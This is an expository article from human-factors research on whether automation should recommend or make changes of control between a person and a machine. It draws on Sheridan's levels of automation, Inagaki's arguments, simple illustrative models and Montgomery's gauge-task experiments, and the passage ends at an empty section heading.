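# Automation that recommends a change of control and automation that makes the change itself

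## Who decides when control changes hands

Control of many tasks can pass back and forth between a person and a machine while the work goes on. A pilot hands the flying to an autopilot after take-off and takes it back before landing, and a driver does much the same with cruise control. Someone or something has to decide when each switch happens. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, designers have two broad options. The machine can recommend a switch and leave the decision to the person, or it can make the switch and then inform the person.

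*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) compares the two kinds of automation in a laboratory task. Undergraduates ran a small fictional plant on a computer screen. They kept the water in two reservoirs between two marks, clicked on a bar whenever it turned red, and watched four gauges, resetting any that rose above a line. The computer could take over only the gauges. A tone sounded when the water passed a mark, when errors on the gauges exceeded 10%, or when the student's clicks came unusually late four times in a row. In one version, the tone meant that the student should press a key to hand over the gauges. Students who didn't press it kept the gauges, but a label on the screen turned from white to blue, then to green, yellow and red. In another version, the computer had already taken over the gauges when the tone sounded.

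For the move to automatic, both versions use the same measurements and the same sound, but they differ in who makes the switch. That difference might affect how much of the task people keep, when they hand it over, and how soon or how often they take it back. People who agree to a switch also may not know what they are agreeing to.

### Terms

A *mode* is the current division of a task between person and machine. The gauges had two modes, manual and automatic. An airliner has more. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes how pilots may steer the lateral path themselves during a climb while automation handles the vertical path, and often leave both to automation in cruise. A *change of control* is a switch from one mode to another. *Handing over* is the person's switch from manual to automatic, and *taking back* is the switch from automatic to manual.

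*Advisory automation* recommends a change of control, which takes effect only if the person makes or accepts it. The *acceptance rate* is the fraction of recommended changes that the person carries out. *Decision-making automation* makes the change itself and informs the person, who may or may not be able to reverse it. Either kind can leave people prone to *mode errors*, in which they lose track of the current mode and do something that would be right in another. For example, a student might lose track of who controls the gauges and try to reset one while the computer has control.

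In *adaptive automation* the machine changes the mode during the task, based on a rule or a measurement, whereas in *adaptable automation* only the person can change it. Advisory automation fits neither definition cleanly, because the machine supplies the rule but the person makes the decision. Older work often calls it "adaptive" anyway. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research, describes adaptive automation as able to turn itself on or off "with or without the explicit consent" of the operator. That definition covers both versions of the gauge task, so a finding about "adaptive automation" may concern either.

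### Three acts in one switch

A change of control involves three acts: noticing that it is due, deciding to make it, and carrying it out. Designs differ in which of these acts they leave to the person.

| Design | Who notices | Who decides | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-switching | Person | Person | Person |
| Recommendation | Machine, sometimes the person too | Person | Person, or the machine after a yes |
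| Veto | Machine | Machine, unless the person objects in time | Machine |
| Automatic switching | Machine | Machine | Machine |

When automation recommends a change of control, it detects the need for the change and the person decides whether to make it. When the person has only a veto, the automation decides and the person can only stop the change. When the automation switches control by itself, the person has no part in detecting the need, making the decision or stopping it, but may still be able to undo the change.

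The machine needs a way to detect when control should change hands, and Inagaki sorts the methods into three families. In the first, a designer defines critical events in advance, which is easy to build but reflects a person's workload only indirectly. In the second, the machine measures performance or bodily signals such as heart rate as the work proceeds. Montgomery's computer measured performance, but a drop in performance shows up only after the person needed help. The third uses a model of the operator, which might give earlier warning if the model is good enough. The same detector can trigger either a recommendation or a takeover. Researchers on cockpit automation distinguished "executive logic", in which the machine prepares everything and waits for approval, from "emergency logic", in which it goes ahead without approval.

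Carrying out the switch is less symmetrical than it looks in the table. A computer can start or stop resetting gauges on its own, but it cannot make the student start resetting them again. When a machine "returns control", it only stops acting, and the person still has to take over.

Classifying designs by who starts the process can hide whether the automation recommends a change or makes it. *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation* (Goodrich and Boer, 2003) puts collision warnings and collision interventions in one category because the machine initiates the response in both. The paper also separates the two ways automation can change a person's behaviour while that person is in control. It can *suggest* a change, by warning or by pointing out a better alternative, or *force* one, by intervening or by blocking what the person does.

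Two older labels describe the middle rows of the table. Under *management by consent*, the machine may not act until the person agrees. Under *management by exception*, it acts unless the person objects. If the operator misses the message, the switch therefore goes through under exception but not under consent. Goodrich and Boer instead use these labels for how the automation is turned off. They call cruise control management by exception because the driver ends it, and an automated lane change management by consent because the driver has agreed to a task with a clear end and the machine stops by itself.

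### The ten levels, applied to the switch

The best-known description of who decides is a scale of levels of automation from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics have complained that the scale gives designers no guidance, but its inventors never meant it to.

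Inagaki reprints the simplified scale that Sheridan published in 1992. People usually use it to describe who chooses and who executes an action in the task, but it fits the decision to change mode just as well. Here is the scale applied to one such decision, whether the computer should take over the gauges.

| Level | What the computer does, in general | Applied to the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The student alone judges when to hand over |
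| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every available mode |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the modes that suit the moment |
| 4 | Suggests one | A tone recommends automatic mode, and the student presses the key |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the person approves | The computer asks, and switches on a yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The computer announces a switch and makes it unless the student objects |
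| 7 | Acts, then always informs | The computer switches and sounds a tone |
| 8 | Acts, then informs if asked | The computer switches silently, and the student can look up the mode |
| 9 | Acts, then informs if it so decides | The computer switches and reports only when its own rule calls for a report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer switches, whatever the student does |

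With only two modes, levels 2 and 3 hardly apply, since the only alternative to the current mode is the other one. Levels 4 and 5 are also nearly the same, because a single key press can both approve a handover and carry it out. The main change comes between levels 5 and 6. Inagaki writes that the person remains the final authority up to level 5 but not above it. His example of level 6 is a system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It warns the pilot to pull up, does not intervene if the pilot does so aggressively, and takes control if the pilot does not respond. The pilot vetoes the automatic takeover by flying the escape manoeuvre manually.

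Both versions of the gauge task rate high on the scale for the task itself, because in automatic mode the computer manages the gauges without asking anyone. For the decision to switch modes, the advisory version is at level 4 and the automatic version is at level 7. The level can also depend on the direction of the switch. Montgomery's advisory version recommended both handing control over and taking it back, so it was at level 4 in both directions. In the experiment that compared the two versions, the automatic one switched only from manual to automatic mode. The student decided, unprompted, when to take control back, which is level 1. A student could therefore undo the computer's switch with one key press, but "level 7" doesn't show this because the scale ranks who makes a decision but not who may reverse it.

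### Advice about the task and advice about control

Most machine advice concerns the task, such as a navigation system's recommendation to turn left. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner, TCAS, calls out "climb, climb, climb", and pilots are supposed to begin the climb within five seconds. Inagaki places TCAS at level 4 because pilots may disregard the call when they are certain that it is wrong. Whether they obey or refuse, the pilots are still flying the aircraft, so the control mode does not change.

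Accepting advice such as "take the wheel" or "let me take the wheel" settles who will make all the turns until the next change of control, whereas a left turn is over in seconds. The driver also needs different knowledge to judge such advice. He can assess "turn left" by looking at the road, but to assess "let me drive" he has to compare how he and the automation would perform over a stretch of road that neither has reached. The comparison was even more awkward in the gauge task. The tone sounded because the student was slow or making mistakes, so the student had to weigh the recommendation while, by the computer's measure, struggling with the task.

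Accepting such advice may also affect how well a person can judge the next recommendation. Someone who has stopped watching the gauges has less information for deciding whether to follow a tone that recommends taking back control. Montgomery cites an experiment by Endsley and Kiris on a simulated driving task in which the automation eventually failed. People who had kept at least some part in the decisions before the failure still understood the situation relatively well. For all these reasons, evidence that people follow or ignore advice about what to do does not automatically apply to advice about who should do it.

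### Control share

*Control share* is the fraction of task time during which the person is in control:

$$\text{control share} = \frac{\text{human time}}{\text{total time}}$$

In an invented example, two operators each work a one-hour shift. The first works with advisory automation. At minute 10 it recommends that she hand over control, and she does. It recommends that she take control back at minutes 20, 30, 40 and 55, and she declines until minute 55. She is therefore in control for 10 + 5 = 15 of the 60 minutes, or 25%. Control changes hands twice, and she makes the decision both times.

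The second operator works with decision-making automation. In one hour, it takes control five times, for three minutes each time, and then returns it to him. He is in control for the other 45 minutes, or 75% of the hour, but the automation decides when all ten switches happen.

So the operator with the final say did a quarter of the work, and the operator with no say did three quarters. Share of the work, number of switches and authority over switching are separate quantities, and a design that raises one may lower another. Acceptance rate is a fourth quantity. The first operator accepted two of five recommendations, or 40%. If she had accepted the recommendation to take back control at minute 20, and no more had followed, her acceptance rate would have risen to 100% and her share of the work from a quarter to 50/60, or about 83%.

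The number of switches should be measured separately because switching itself has drawbacks. The Navy programme studied this number under the name "cycles of automation". Montgomery warns that systems that react to moment-to-moment performance can switch rapidly between modes, making it harder for people to know which mode they are in.

The share can be measured in steps or in minutes, and the results may differ. In one mode of the Aegis naval combat system, as Inagaki describes it, the weapon-delivery process runs automatically except that an operator must press the fire button. That is a tiny share of the steps, but the weapon can't be fired without it. The task being measured also has to be specified, since Montgomery's students never gave up the reservoirs, whatever happened to the gauges. Montgomery recorded how many screen updates passed in automatic mode, which has to be divided by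 the total number of updates in the session to give a share.

Control does not always belong to one party at a time. Inagaki follows Sheridan in separating *trading* control, where person and machine alternate, from *sharing* it, where both act at once, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little force to the driver's steering. Control share is clear-cut only for trading. The sidewalk delivery robot in *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) has an autopilot mode and a "takeover" mode, but in takeover the person types an instruction, draws a path or sets an arrow, and the AI keeps driving the wheels. Whether that time counts as human control depends on whether "control" means choosing the route or moving the robot. The paper reports a cut of more than 44% in the frequency of takeovers and, separately, a cut of more than 70% in human work against its baselines, but neither figure measures control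 share.

### The dispute over final authority

Early designers divided work between people and machines once, at the design stage. A list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951 set out what people did better (improvising, exercising judgment) and what machines did better (responding quickly, repeating actions precisely), and designers could assign each function accordingly. The assignment then stayed fixed, even when the person was tired or overloaded.

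The alternative emerged in 1974, in a US Air Force-sponsored project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. According to Inagaki's history, the investigators kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The engineer William Rouse later recalled that frustration with Fitts-style lists led to the question of why a function should belong strictly to one performer if either could do it acceptably. Rouse called the result *adaptive aiding*. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) quotes his 1988 criteria. Under these, help must increase when a person's performance would otherwise degrade unacceptably, and the aid, rather than the overloaded person, will quite likely have to initiate the change.

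Letting automation change control itself conflicts with the principle of *human-centred automation*, associated with Charles Billings and David Woods, which holds that the person must remain the final authority and that only the person may decide how and when the division of work changes. Rouse argued against leaving everything to the person because anyone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage without it. One argument for leaving the decision to the person is reliability. Computers fail through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, and if a computer may switch modes on its own, people may have to monitor the switching as well as the work.

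The Navy researchers proposed a compromise they called "implicit pilot consent", in which automation would take over the harder or less rewarding tasks, since pilots tend towards the easier and more rewarding ones anyway. But this relies on a prediction of what a pilot would want, and even when the prediction is correct, the pilot has not been asked.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to when the three acts are considered separately. Rouse's argument is mainly a reason not to rely on an overloaded person to notice that help is due, while the human-centred principle concerns who decides. A recommendation satisfies both if the person has the time and attention to answer it. The disagreement is then about cases in which answering takes too much time or attention, or the answer comes too late. Inagaki thinks that the machine should sometimes have the authority, but holds that qualitative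 discussion cannot settle which cases those are, and turns to experiments, simulations and mathematical models.

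## What models predict about control share and errors

### Control share when people can refuse

Suppose a task has a manual mode and an automatic mode, and a detector in the machine calls for a switch at random moments but at a steady average rate. It calls for automatic mode $a$ times an hour while the person is in control, and for manual mode $b$ times an hour while the machine is in control. This model and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from the literature.

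If the machine makes every switch itself, then over a long session there must be about as many switches in one direction as in the other. With $H$ for the human control share,

$$Ha = (1-H)\,b, \quad\text{so}\quad H = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the person's spells of control last half an hour on average and the machine's last an hour, so the human share is 0.33.

Now suppose the machine only recommends. The person accepts a recommendation to hand over with probability $p$, and a recommendation to take back with probability $q$. Switches then happen at rates $pa$ and $qb$, and the share becomes

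$$H = \frac{qb}{pa+qb}$$

| Design | Human share | Switches per hour | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine switches by itself | 0.33 | 1.33 | – |
| Advice, $p=0.5$, $q=0.5$ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Advice, $p=0.5$, $q=0.9$ | 0.47 | 0.95 | 64% |
| Advice, $p=0.9$, $q=0.5$ | 0.22 | 0.78 | 64% |

Someone who refuses half of the recommendations in each direction does the same share of the task as someone whose automation makes every change itself, but control switches half as often. The share depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$. Recommending changes instead of making them therefore affects how much of the task people do only if they accept changes in one direction more readily than in the other, or if they also switch control without a recommendation.

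The last two rows have the same overall acceptance rate, $2pq/(p+q)$, because swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change it. Yet the person in one row keeps nearly half the task, and the person in the other keeps less than a quarter. An experiment that reports only a single acceptance rate can't show whether control shifted toward the person or the automation.

People's own switches also change their share of control more when the automation only recommends changes. If a person accepts half of the recommendations in each direction and also takes control back unprompted 0.5 times per hour of automatic mode, her share rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If the machine made all its switches itself, the same rate of unprompted switches would give her a share of only 0.43.

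The model assumes that the rates stay constant and that the machine doesn't repeat refused advice. If the machine repeated each refused recommendation every minute until the person accepted it, someone with $p = 0.5$ would delay each handover by only a minute on average. With $q = 0.9$, her share would then be 0.34 instead of 0.47, so repeated advice would have nearly the same effect as automatic switching. The rates may also change. In Montgomery's gauge task, a student who refused help and kept making errors could expect to hear the tone again.

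### When asking costs less than switching

Control share doesn't measure errors, so a second illustration compares the losses under the two designs each time the machine proposes a switch. Let $s$ be the probability that the proposed switch is right. The person accepts a right proposal in time with probability $r$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Let $M$ be the loss from a missed switch, $F$ the loss from a false switch, and $c$ the loss from asking, for instance through distraction.

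Automatic switching goes wrong only when the proposal is wrong, so its expected loss is $(1-s)F$. With advice, the person may fail to accept a right proposal or may accept a wrong one, and the asking always costs something:

$$s(1-r)M + (1-s)fF + c$$

Advice is therefore better when

$$s(1-r)M + c < (1-s)(1-f)F$$

The left side is what asking loses, and the right side is what the person saves by refusing wrong proposals.

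Suppose 70% of the proposals are right, a missed switch and a false switch each carry a loss of 10, and asking carries a loss of 0.2. With plenty of time, the person accepts 90% of the right proposals and 30% of the wrong ones. Compared with automatic switching, advice then adds an expected loss of 0.9 per proposal from missed switches and asking, but avoids 2.1 from false switches. Its total expected loss is 1.8 per proposal, against 3.0 for automatic switching.

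If the person has less time to answer and so accepts only 50% of the right proposals and 15% of the wrong ones, the left side rises to 3.7 and the right side to 2.55. Automatic switching still loses 3.0 per proposal, but advice now loses 4.15, even though the machine's accuracy and the loss from each mistake are unchanged.

The person must also be able to tell right proposals from wrong ones. If $r = f$, the inequality can hold only when $sM < (1-s)F$. In that case, never switching would have a lower expected loss than always switching, so the machine shouldn't propose switches.

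The closest published counterpart concerns emergency braking. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a car whose driver hasn't braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. The computer has to recognise the danger, with probability $d$, and recognise that the driver isn't braking, with probability $n$. If these two judgments fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are

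$$P_{\text{warning}} = d\,n\,r, \qquad P_{\text{action}} = d\,n$$

where $r$ is the chance that the driver responds to the warning. With invented values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8, a warning prevents 72% of the accidents and automatic braking 90%. Since $r$ can't exceed 1, a warning could never have come out ahead on this measure.

False alarms are equally frequent under both designs, but a false warning annoys the driver and may make them distrust the system, while false braking may get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss these harms but leave them out of their equations, so their proof covers only accident prevention. They also point out that the computer would make fewer false alarms if it waited for more evidence, but waiting hurts warnings more than automatic braking because it uses up the time the driver needs to respond.

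### Inagaki's argument from lack of time

Inagaki challenges the principle of human-centred automation, which has a counterpart in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic. The convention requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan observe that if this means the human must always be in control, automatic emergency braking isn't allowed, however many accidents it prevents.

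Inagaki's main counterexample comes from aviation. An engine fails while an airliner is accelerating down the runway. The pilot should abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to pull back the throttles. The sensor can also give a false alert, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

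Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert, allowing for pilots who misread the situation and for pilots who can't tell whether the alert is true. By this calculation, the pilot should decide when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

If the model's assumptions about hesitation and costs are right, this is enough to refute a principle meant to hold on every occasion, but it doesn't show how often the principle fails.

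Inagaki also worked out that leaving the decision with the pilot throughout would require the cockpit display to read "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". An engine failure means abort before V1 and go after it, and pilots can misinterpret the message under pressure. But a pilot who has only a second to obey "Abort" can hardly weigh it as a recommendation. In a later experiment, Inagaki and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could be traded between pilot and computer.

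Inagaki and two other colleagues simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a pressurised water reactor, using software that estimates mental workload from moment to moment. They compared a computer that asks the operator for approval, one that allows a limited time for a veto, and one that acts and then informs the operator. The procedure finished soonest on average with the veto version, while the version that acted and then informed gave the best result for workload. Asking for approval was best on neither measure, and the choice between the other two depends on whether time or workload matters more.

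Inagaki's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving* later applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. It presents a method for designing machine-initiated switches of control at SAE levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the car drives itself but the person must take over on request. At level 4, the car can drive without the person under set conditions.

### Switching costs and the propensity to override

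The expected-loss comparison treats each switch in isolation, but a switch that helps now may not be worth making if control has to change back a moment later. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a model, Flip-Team, that plans a whole sequence of switches at once. At each time step, the person and the machine can each stay idle or act to move control to the other side. Acting carries a penalty, which for the person represents things like attention and mental load. Both sides try to minimise the same total, so their goals never conflict.

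The rules for who ends up in control aren't symmetrical:

| In control now | Only the person acts | Only the machine acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person keeps control | Person keeps control | Machine gets control |
| Machine | Person gets control with probability $\omega$ | Machine keeps control | Person gets control |

Control passes from the person to the machine only by agreement, but the person can take control from the machine without agreement. The machine also can't transfer control to a person who does nothing.

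The probability $\omega$ is the person's *override propensity*, the likelihood that she really does take over when the machine hasn't asked her to. Suppose the machine is in control and moving control to the person would save an amount $D$ in future costs. Let $k_H$ and $k_M$ be the costs of acting for the person and the machine. An override then gains $\omega D - k_H$ on average, and an agreed transfer gains $D - k_H - k_M$. The override is worth attempting if $D$ is more than $k_H/\omega$, but the agreed transfer is better still if $D$ is more than $k_M/(1-\omega)$. There is room between these two values only if

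$$\omega \ge \frac{k_H}{k_H + k_M}$$

With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. For operators whose propensity is below the threshold, an override is never the best option, and the machine should either keep control or ask them to take it. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting these operators or making it easier for them to switch. They suspect that an operator whose propensity stays well above the threshold is intervening too much.

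Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a target height. The simulated human corrected errors faster than the autopilot but incurred a larger penalty for acting (0.3 versus 0.2), which puts the threshold at 0.6. They set the override propensity by hand at 0.3 early in the descent, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end.

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Human share |
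|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than with the human in control throughout and 11% lower than with the autopilot in control throughout. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which don't match its results table. The simple rule in the last row did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, but the rule made half as many switches as Flip-Team, so bad timing seems a better explanation. Designs like the gauge task, where a threshold on errors also triggered the switch, may have the same problem.

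The savings are small and depend on an unrealistic operator. The descent lasts three seconds (30 steps of 0.1 seconds), and control switches between the operator and the automation almost twice in that time. A real person could hardly take control, do something useful and give it back that quickly.

### Advising, asking for permission and executing

Flip-Team represents the person's response as one number. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) instead splits an interaction into three stages. One side proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the outcome determines what gets executed and by whom. In this formalism, a robot can execute an action directly, advise it, request authorisation for it, or do nothing.

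A person who accepts the robot's advice carries out the action herself, but if she authorises the action, the robot carries it out. This is the difference between levels 4 and 5 on Sheridan's scale, and it matters whenever the person and the robot would get different results from the same action. The proposals are mostly about the task, such as which way to go, but refusing authorisation also passes control to her.

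Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that a standard Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with some probability, could represent the same interactions. They claim the advantage of their approach is that a designer can change the assumptions about how people evaluate proposals without rewriting the model of the task.

Their worked example has three bridges, each with an immediate payoff and a chance of a later one.

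| Bridge | Immediate payoff, human | Immediate payoff, robot | Later payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10, with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150, with probability 0.99 |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112, with probability 0.9 |

The human is short-sighted and counts later payoffs at a fifth of their value, while the robot counts them almost in full. Left alone, the human takes bridge 1, worth 16.6 to her, and the robot takes bridge 3, worth about 120. The best outcome is for the human to cross bridge 2 on the robot's advice, which is worth about 132 on the robot's long view. If she refuses, she falls back on bridge 1. With acceptance probability $\rho$, advice is worth

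$$132\rho + 16.6(1-\rho)$$

This exceeds 120 only if $\rho$ is about 0.90 or more. With an acceptance probability of 0.2, advice is worth only about 40. Advice helps here because the human can cross bridge 2 at a lower cost than the robot, whereas in the expected-loss comparison it helped because of her judgment.

The calculation values an accepted proposal on the robot's long view and a refused one on the human's short view. Using the long view for both only moves the threshold to 0.89. The harder problem is that the robot needs the human to accept its advice nine times out of ten, but in the example she values bridge 2 at 14.7, less than bridge 1, so she has a reason to refuse.

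In a larger simulation, Shekhar and colleagues used a formula that includes the person's attention to calculate how likely she was to accept advice. Just above the second bridge, the chance that she would accept advice to cross rose from 0.47 at the lowest attention to 0.86 at the highest. The robot's best advice also changed, from turning left at low attention to crossing at high attention. Advice optimised in this way therefore depends on which route is best, how likely the person is to accept the advice, and how well she would carry it out.

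### Assumptions about people

The acceptance probabilities in the bridge example and the override propensities in the drone simulation don't come from observations of people. Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate override propensity during use by counting how often an operator takes over without a request from the machine. But an operator may leave the machine alone because she isn't paying attention or because it is doing well. The count is the same in both cases, so the advice is to alert her either way. Their model also calculates the best moment for an override and then treats whether it happens as a matter of chance. A real operator may fail to act because she has misjudged the situation, and she may also take over when she shouldn't.

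*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship-docking system whose controller chooses among five modes, from giving information to requesting a manual takeover. The controller minimises the sum of the remaining risk, the risk that the sensors are misleading, the operator's workload and a penalty for switching modes. As written, the sensor term is the same for every mode, so it can't affect which mode gives the lowest sum. In practice, a table of rules determines the mode, and it restricts automation when the sensor data is doubtful, even if the ship seems safe.

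The trials covered 40 runs on a research workboat, but the researchers didn't measure workload, so the workload term in the formula remains a guess. Two operators accepted 14 of the 16 recommendations they answered. They took 4.8 seconds to respond on average and 2.6 seconds at the fastest. Operators that slow would miss any switch due within two seconds, the kind of case Inagaki had in mind.

The illustrative models also assume that the same person behaves the same way under either design. A driver who knows that the car will brake by itself may watch the road less. Someone who has to answer many recommendations may start accepting them without checking, which brings $f$ closer to $r$ and removes the reason for asking.

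Acceptance may also depend on what the machine takes over. Inagaki and Sheridan also model a driver who starts to change lanes when a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel while still letting him override it, or block the steering altogether. Their model predicts that blocking prevents the most accidents. But in earlier simulator experiments, drivers who readily accepted automatic braking didn't fully accept blocked steering, even though the computer made no errors. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a takeover that does what they failed to do and resist one that stops them from doing what they want. An acceptance probability that depends only on the direction of the switch can't capture that difference, since the machine takes control from the driver in both cases.

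## Experiments that compare a recommended switch with an automatic one

A clean comparison would keep the task and the detector the same and vary only who makes the switch. Three experiments published between 1999 and 2003 come close. All three used students in laboratory tasks, and something other than who made the switch could explain each result.

### Control share in the gauge task

The second of Montgomery's two experiments with the gauge task is the most informative. Montgomery tested 22 undergraduates and kept the 18 who met a minimum standard of speed and score. Each worked under every version of the switching rule, so differences in results between versions can't come from differences between people. The monitoring periods lasted less than ten minutes. The periods also differed in how much water left the reservoirs and in whether the screen advanced before a slow student had responded.

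The three relevant versions are the advisory one, the automatic one and self-switching. The automatic one is called "automatic handover" below because the computer took over the gauges but left the student to take them back. In self-switching, the student pressed a key to switch whenever she liked, and the computer never prompted her.

The advisory version repeated its recommendation if the student ignored the first tone and her performance stayed on the wrong side of the limit. Each further signal changed the mode label to its next colour, so a red label meant the student had let about four recommendations pass. Recommendations to take the gauges back followed the same sequence. The student could also wait for her performance to recover, which removed the reason for the signal.

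| Version | Updates in automatic mode | Student's share of the gauges (estimate) | Gauge events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-switching | 20.5 | 79% | 86% |
| Advice | 39.4 | 59% | 89.5% |
| Automatic handover | 62.8 | 35% | 95.1% |

The shares are estimates because Montgomery counts the screen updates in automatic mode but doesn't give the total in a monitoring period. That total can be estimated from the scoring rules, assuming that a student earned 20 points for each update in which the reservoirs were within their limits and lost 20 for each one in which they weren't. She also earned 20 for every gauge event she reset, lost 20 for every one she missed, and lost 250 each time the plant shut down for an emergency reset. Gauge events came up about 0.42 times per update. In the first experiment, self-switching students averaged 1,714 points, which under these rules implies about 99 updates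 per period. The same calculation gives between 93 and 97 for other conditions, and the table uses 97.

On these estimates, students kept about four-fifths of the gauge work when the computer didn't intervene, three-fifths when it advised them, and a little over a third when it took over the gauges itself. The gap of 23 updates between advice and automatic handover is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the two versions also differed in how students got the gauges back, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of advice alone.

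The comparison between self-switching and advice is simpler because in both versions only the student could switch, and she used the same key. Adding the tone and the colours nearly doubled the time spent in automatic mode.

The students also had a reason to resist, because resets made by the computer earned them nothing. A student who caught 86% of gauge events gave up about 6 points with each update in automatic mode. Montgomery told the students that they could score more by keeping control of the gauges, as long as they avoided emergency resets and stayed fairly accurate. An emergency reset lost them as many points as 41 updates in automatic mode, so handing over the gauges would have raised their scores if it had prevented enough emergency resets. But the switching method had no overall effect on emergency resets, or on how often the water passed a mark, in either experiment. With the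 basic version of the computer's rule, students scored fewer points when the computer advised them than when they switched unprompted.

It is unclear how strongly the points motivated the students, since Montgomery paid them the minimum wage for taking part. The scoring may still explain why self-switchers used automatic mode so little. In the first experiment, they didn't increase their use of it when the reservoirs became harder to control. Rouse would have expected this of overloaded people, who lack the attention to call for help, but people who understood the scoring would also have behaved this way.

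In half of the advisory and automatic periods, a signal or takeover came as soon as performance passed a limit. In the other half, it came only after performance had kept getting worse past the limit for two updates in a row. Averaged over the advisory and automatic versions, requiring two updates cut the time in automatic mode from 57 updates to 45 and raised the score from 1,377 points to 1,577. This rule changed the time in automatic mode about half as much as replacing automatic handover with advice did. A time limit on responses had a slightly larger effect than the rule, raising the time in automatic mode from 44 updates to 58.

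### Who takes the gauges back

A student who didn't think about the gauges would leave them with the computer under automatic handover, but under advice a tone would prompt her to take them back. Some of the 23-update gap must come from that difference, and Montgomery's first experiment can be used to estimate how much.

In that experiment, 17 students worked with five versions of the task. One was self-switching. In the other four, the computer switched the gauges either only to automatic mode or in both directions, based on performance on either the reservoirs alone or all three tasks. Letting the computer switch the gauges back to manual as well as to automatic cut the average time in automatic mode from 53 updates to 30. The second experiment used the rule based on all three tasks, so the relevant comparison is the one for that rule.

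Montgomery doesn't list the time in automatic mode for each combination of rule and direction, but the scores allow a reconstruction. To see how students would have scored if the computer's resets had counted, Montgomery added 20 points for each gauge event that probably occurred in automatic mode. Since there were 0.42 such events per update,

$$\text{updates in automatic mode} = \frac{\text{adjusted points} - \text{original points}}{20 \times 0.42}$$

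This gives 18.8 updates for self-switching, almost exactly the published 18.7. For the computer's versions, the averages reconstructed this way are within 2.5 updates of the published ones. The scores for two-way automatic switching on the three-task rule were 1,944 and 1,544, which gives about 48 updates.

The advisory figure in the table, 39.4 updates, also needs adjusting, because it averages over both versions of the rule and the first experiment used only the basic one. Students spent about 6 more updates in automatic mode with the basic rule than the average for both rules. If that difference was the same under advice as under automatic handover, students who were advised using the basic rule spent about 46 updates in automatic mode. Montgomery reports no sign that the difference varied between the two.

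| Design, all on the basic three-task rule | Experiment | Updates in automatic mode (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hands over, student takes back | 1 | 60 |
| Computer hands over, student takes back | 2 | 69 |
| Computer switches both ways | 1 | 48 |
| Computer advises both ways | 2 | 46 |

When the computer handles both directions in both designs, the gap between automatic switching and advice falls from 23 updates to 2. This comparison is rough because it spans two groups of students and different levels of difficulty. The average amount of water drawn from the reservoirs was the same in both experiments, and self-switchers behaved similarly, but students in the second experiment spent about 9 more updates in automatic mode under the one design that appears in both. If they would also have spent 9 more under two-way automatic switching, the figure for that design would be 57 updates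 and the gap would be 11.

Between half and nine-tenths of the reported gap seems to come from the return switch. Advice may still leave people with more of the task than automatic switching does. But an experiment that compares the two will greatly overstate the effect of advice if it leaves the return unprompted in only one of them.

When left alone, the students handed the gauges to the computer for only about 20 updates. They let it keep the gauges for 60 or more once it had taken them, although one key press would have undone the takeover and they earned points for keeping the gauges themselves. Montgomery suspected from an earlier pilot study that people tend to leave a task in automatic mode once it is there. If this inertia explains the result, the right to reverse a machine's decision protects a person's share of control much less than the right to make the decision.

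Another explanation is less favorable to the design. A student who took back the gauges while her performance was still past the limit could have lost them again almost at once, so sixty updates in automatic mode could consist of many short periods that she did not want. The number of switches would distinguish the two explanations, but Montgomery reports only total time.

In the missing condition, the computer would recommend handing over control and make no recommendation about taking it back. The same students would also use automatic handover, so the two versions would differ only in whether the student or the computer switched to automatic mode.

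### Accuracy and mode errors

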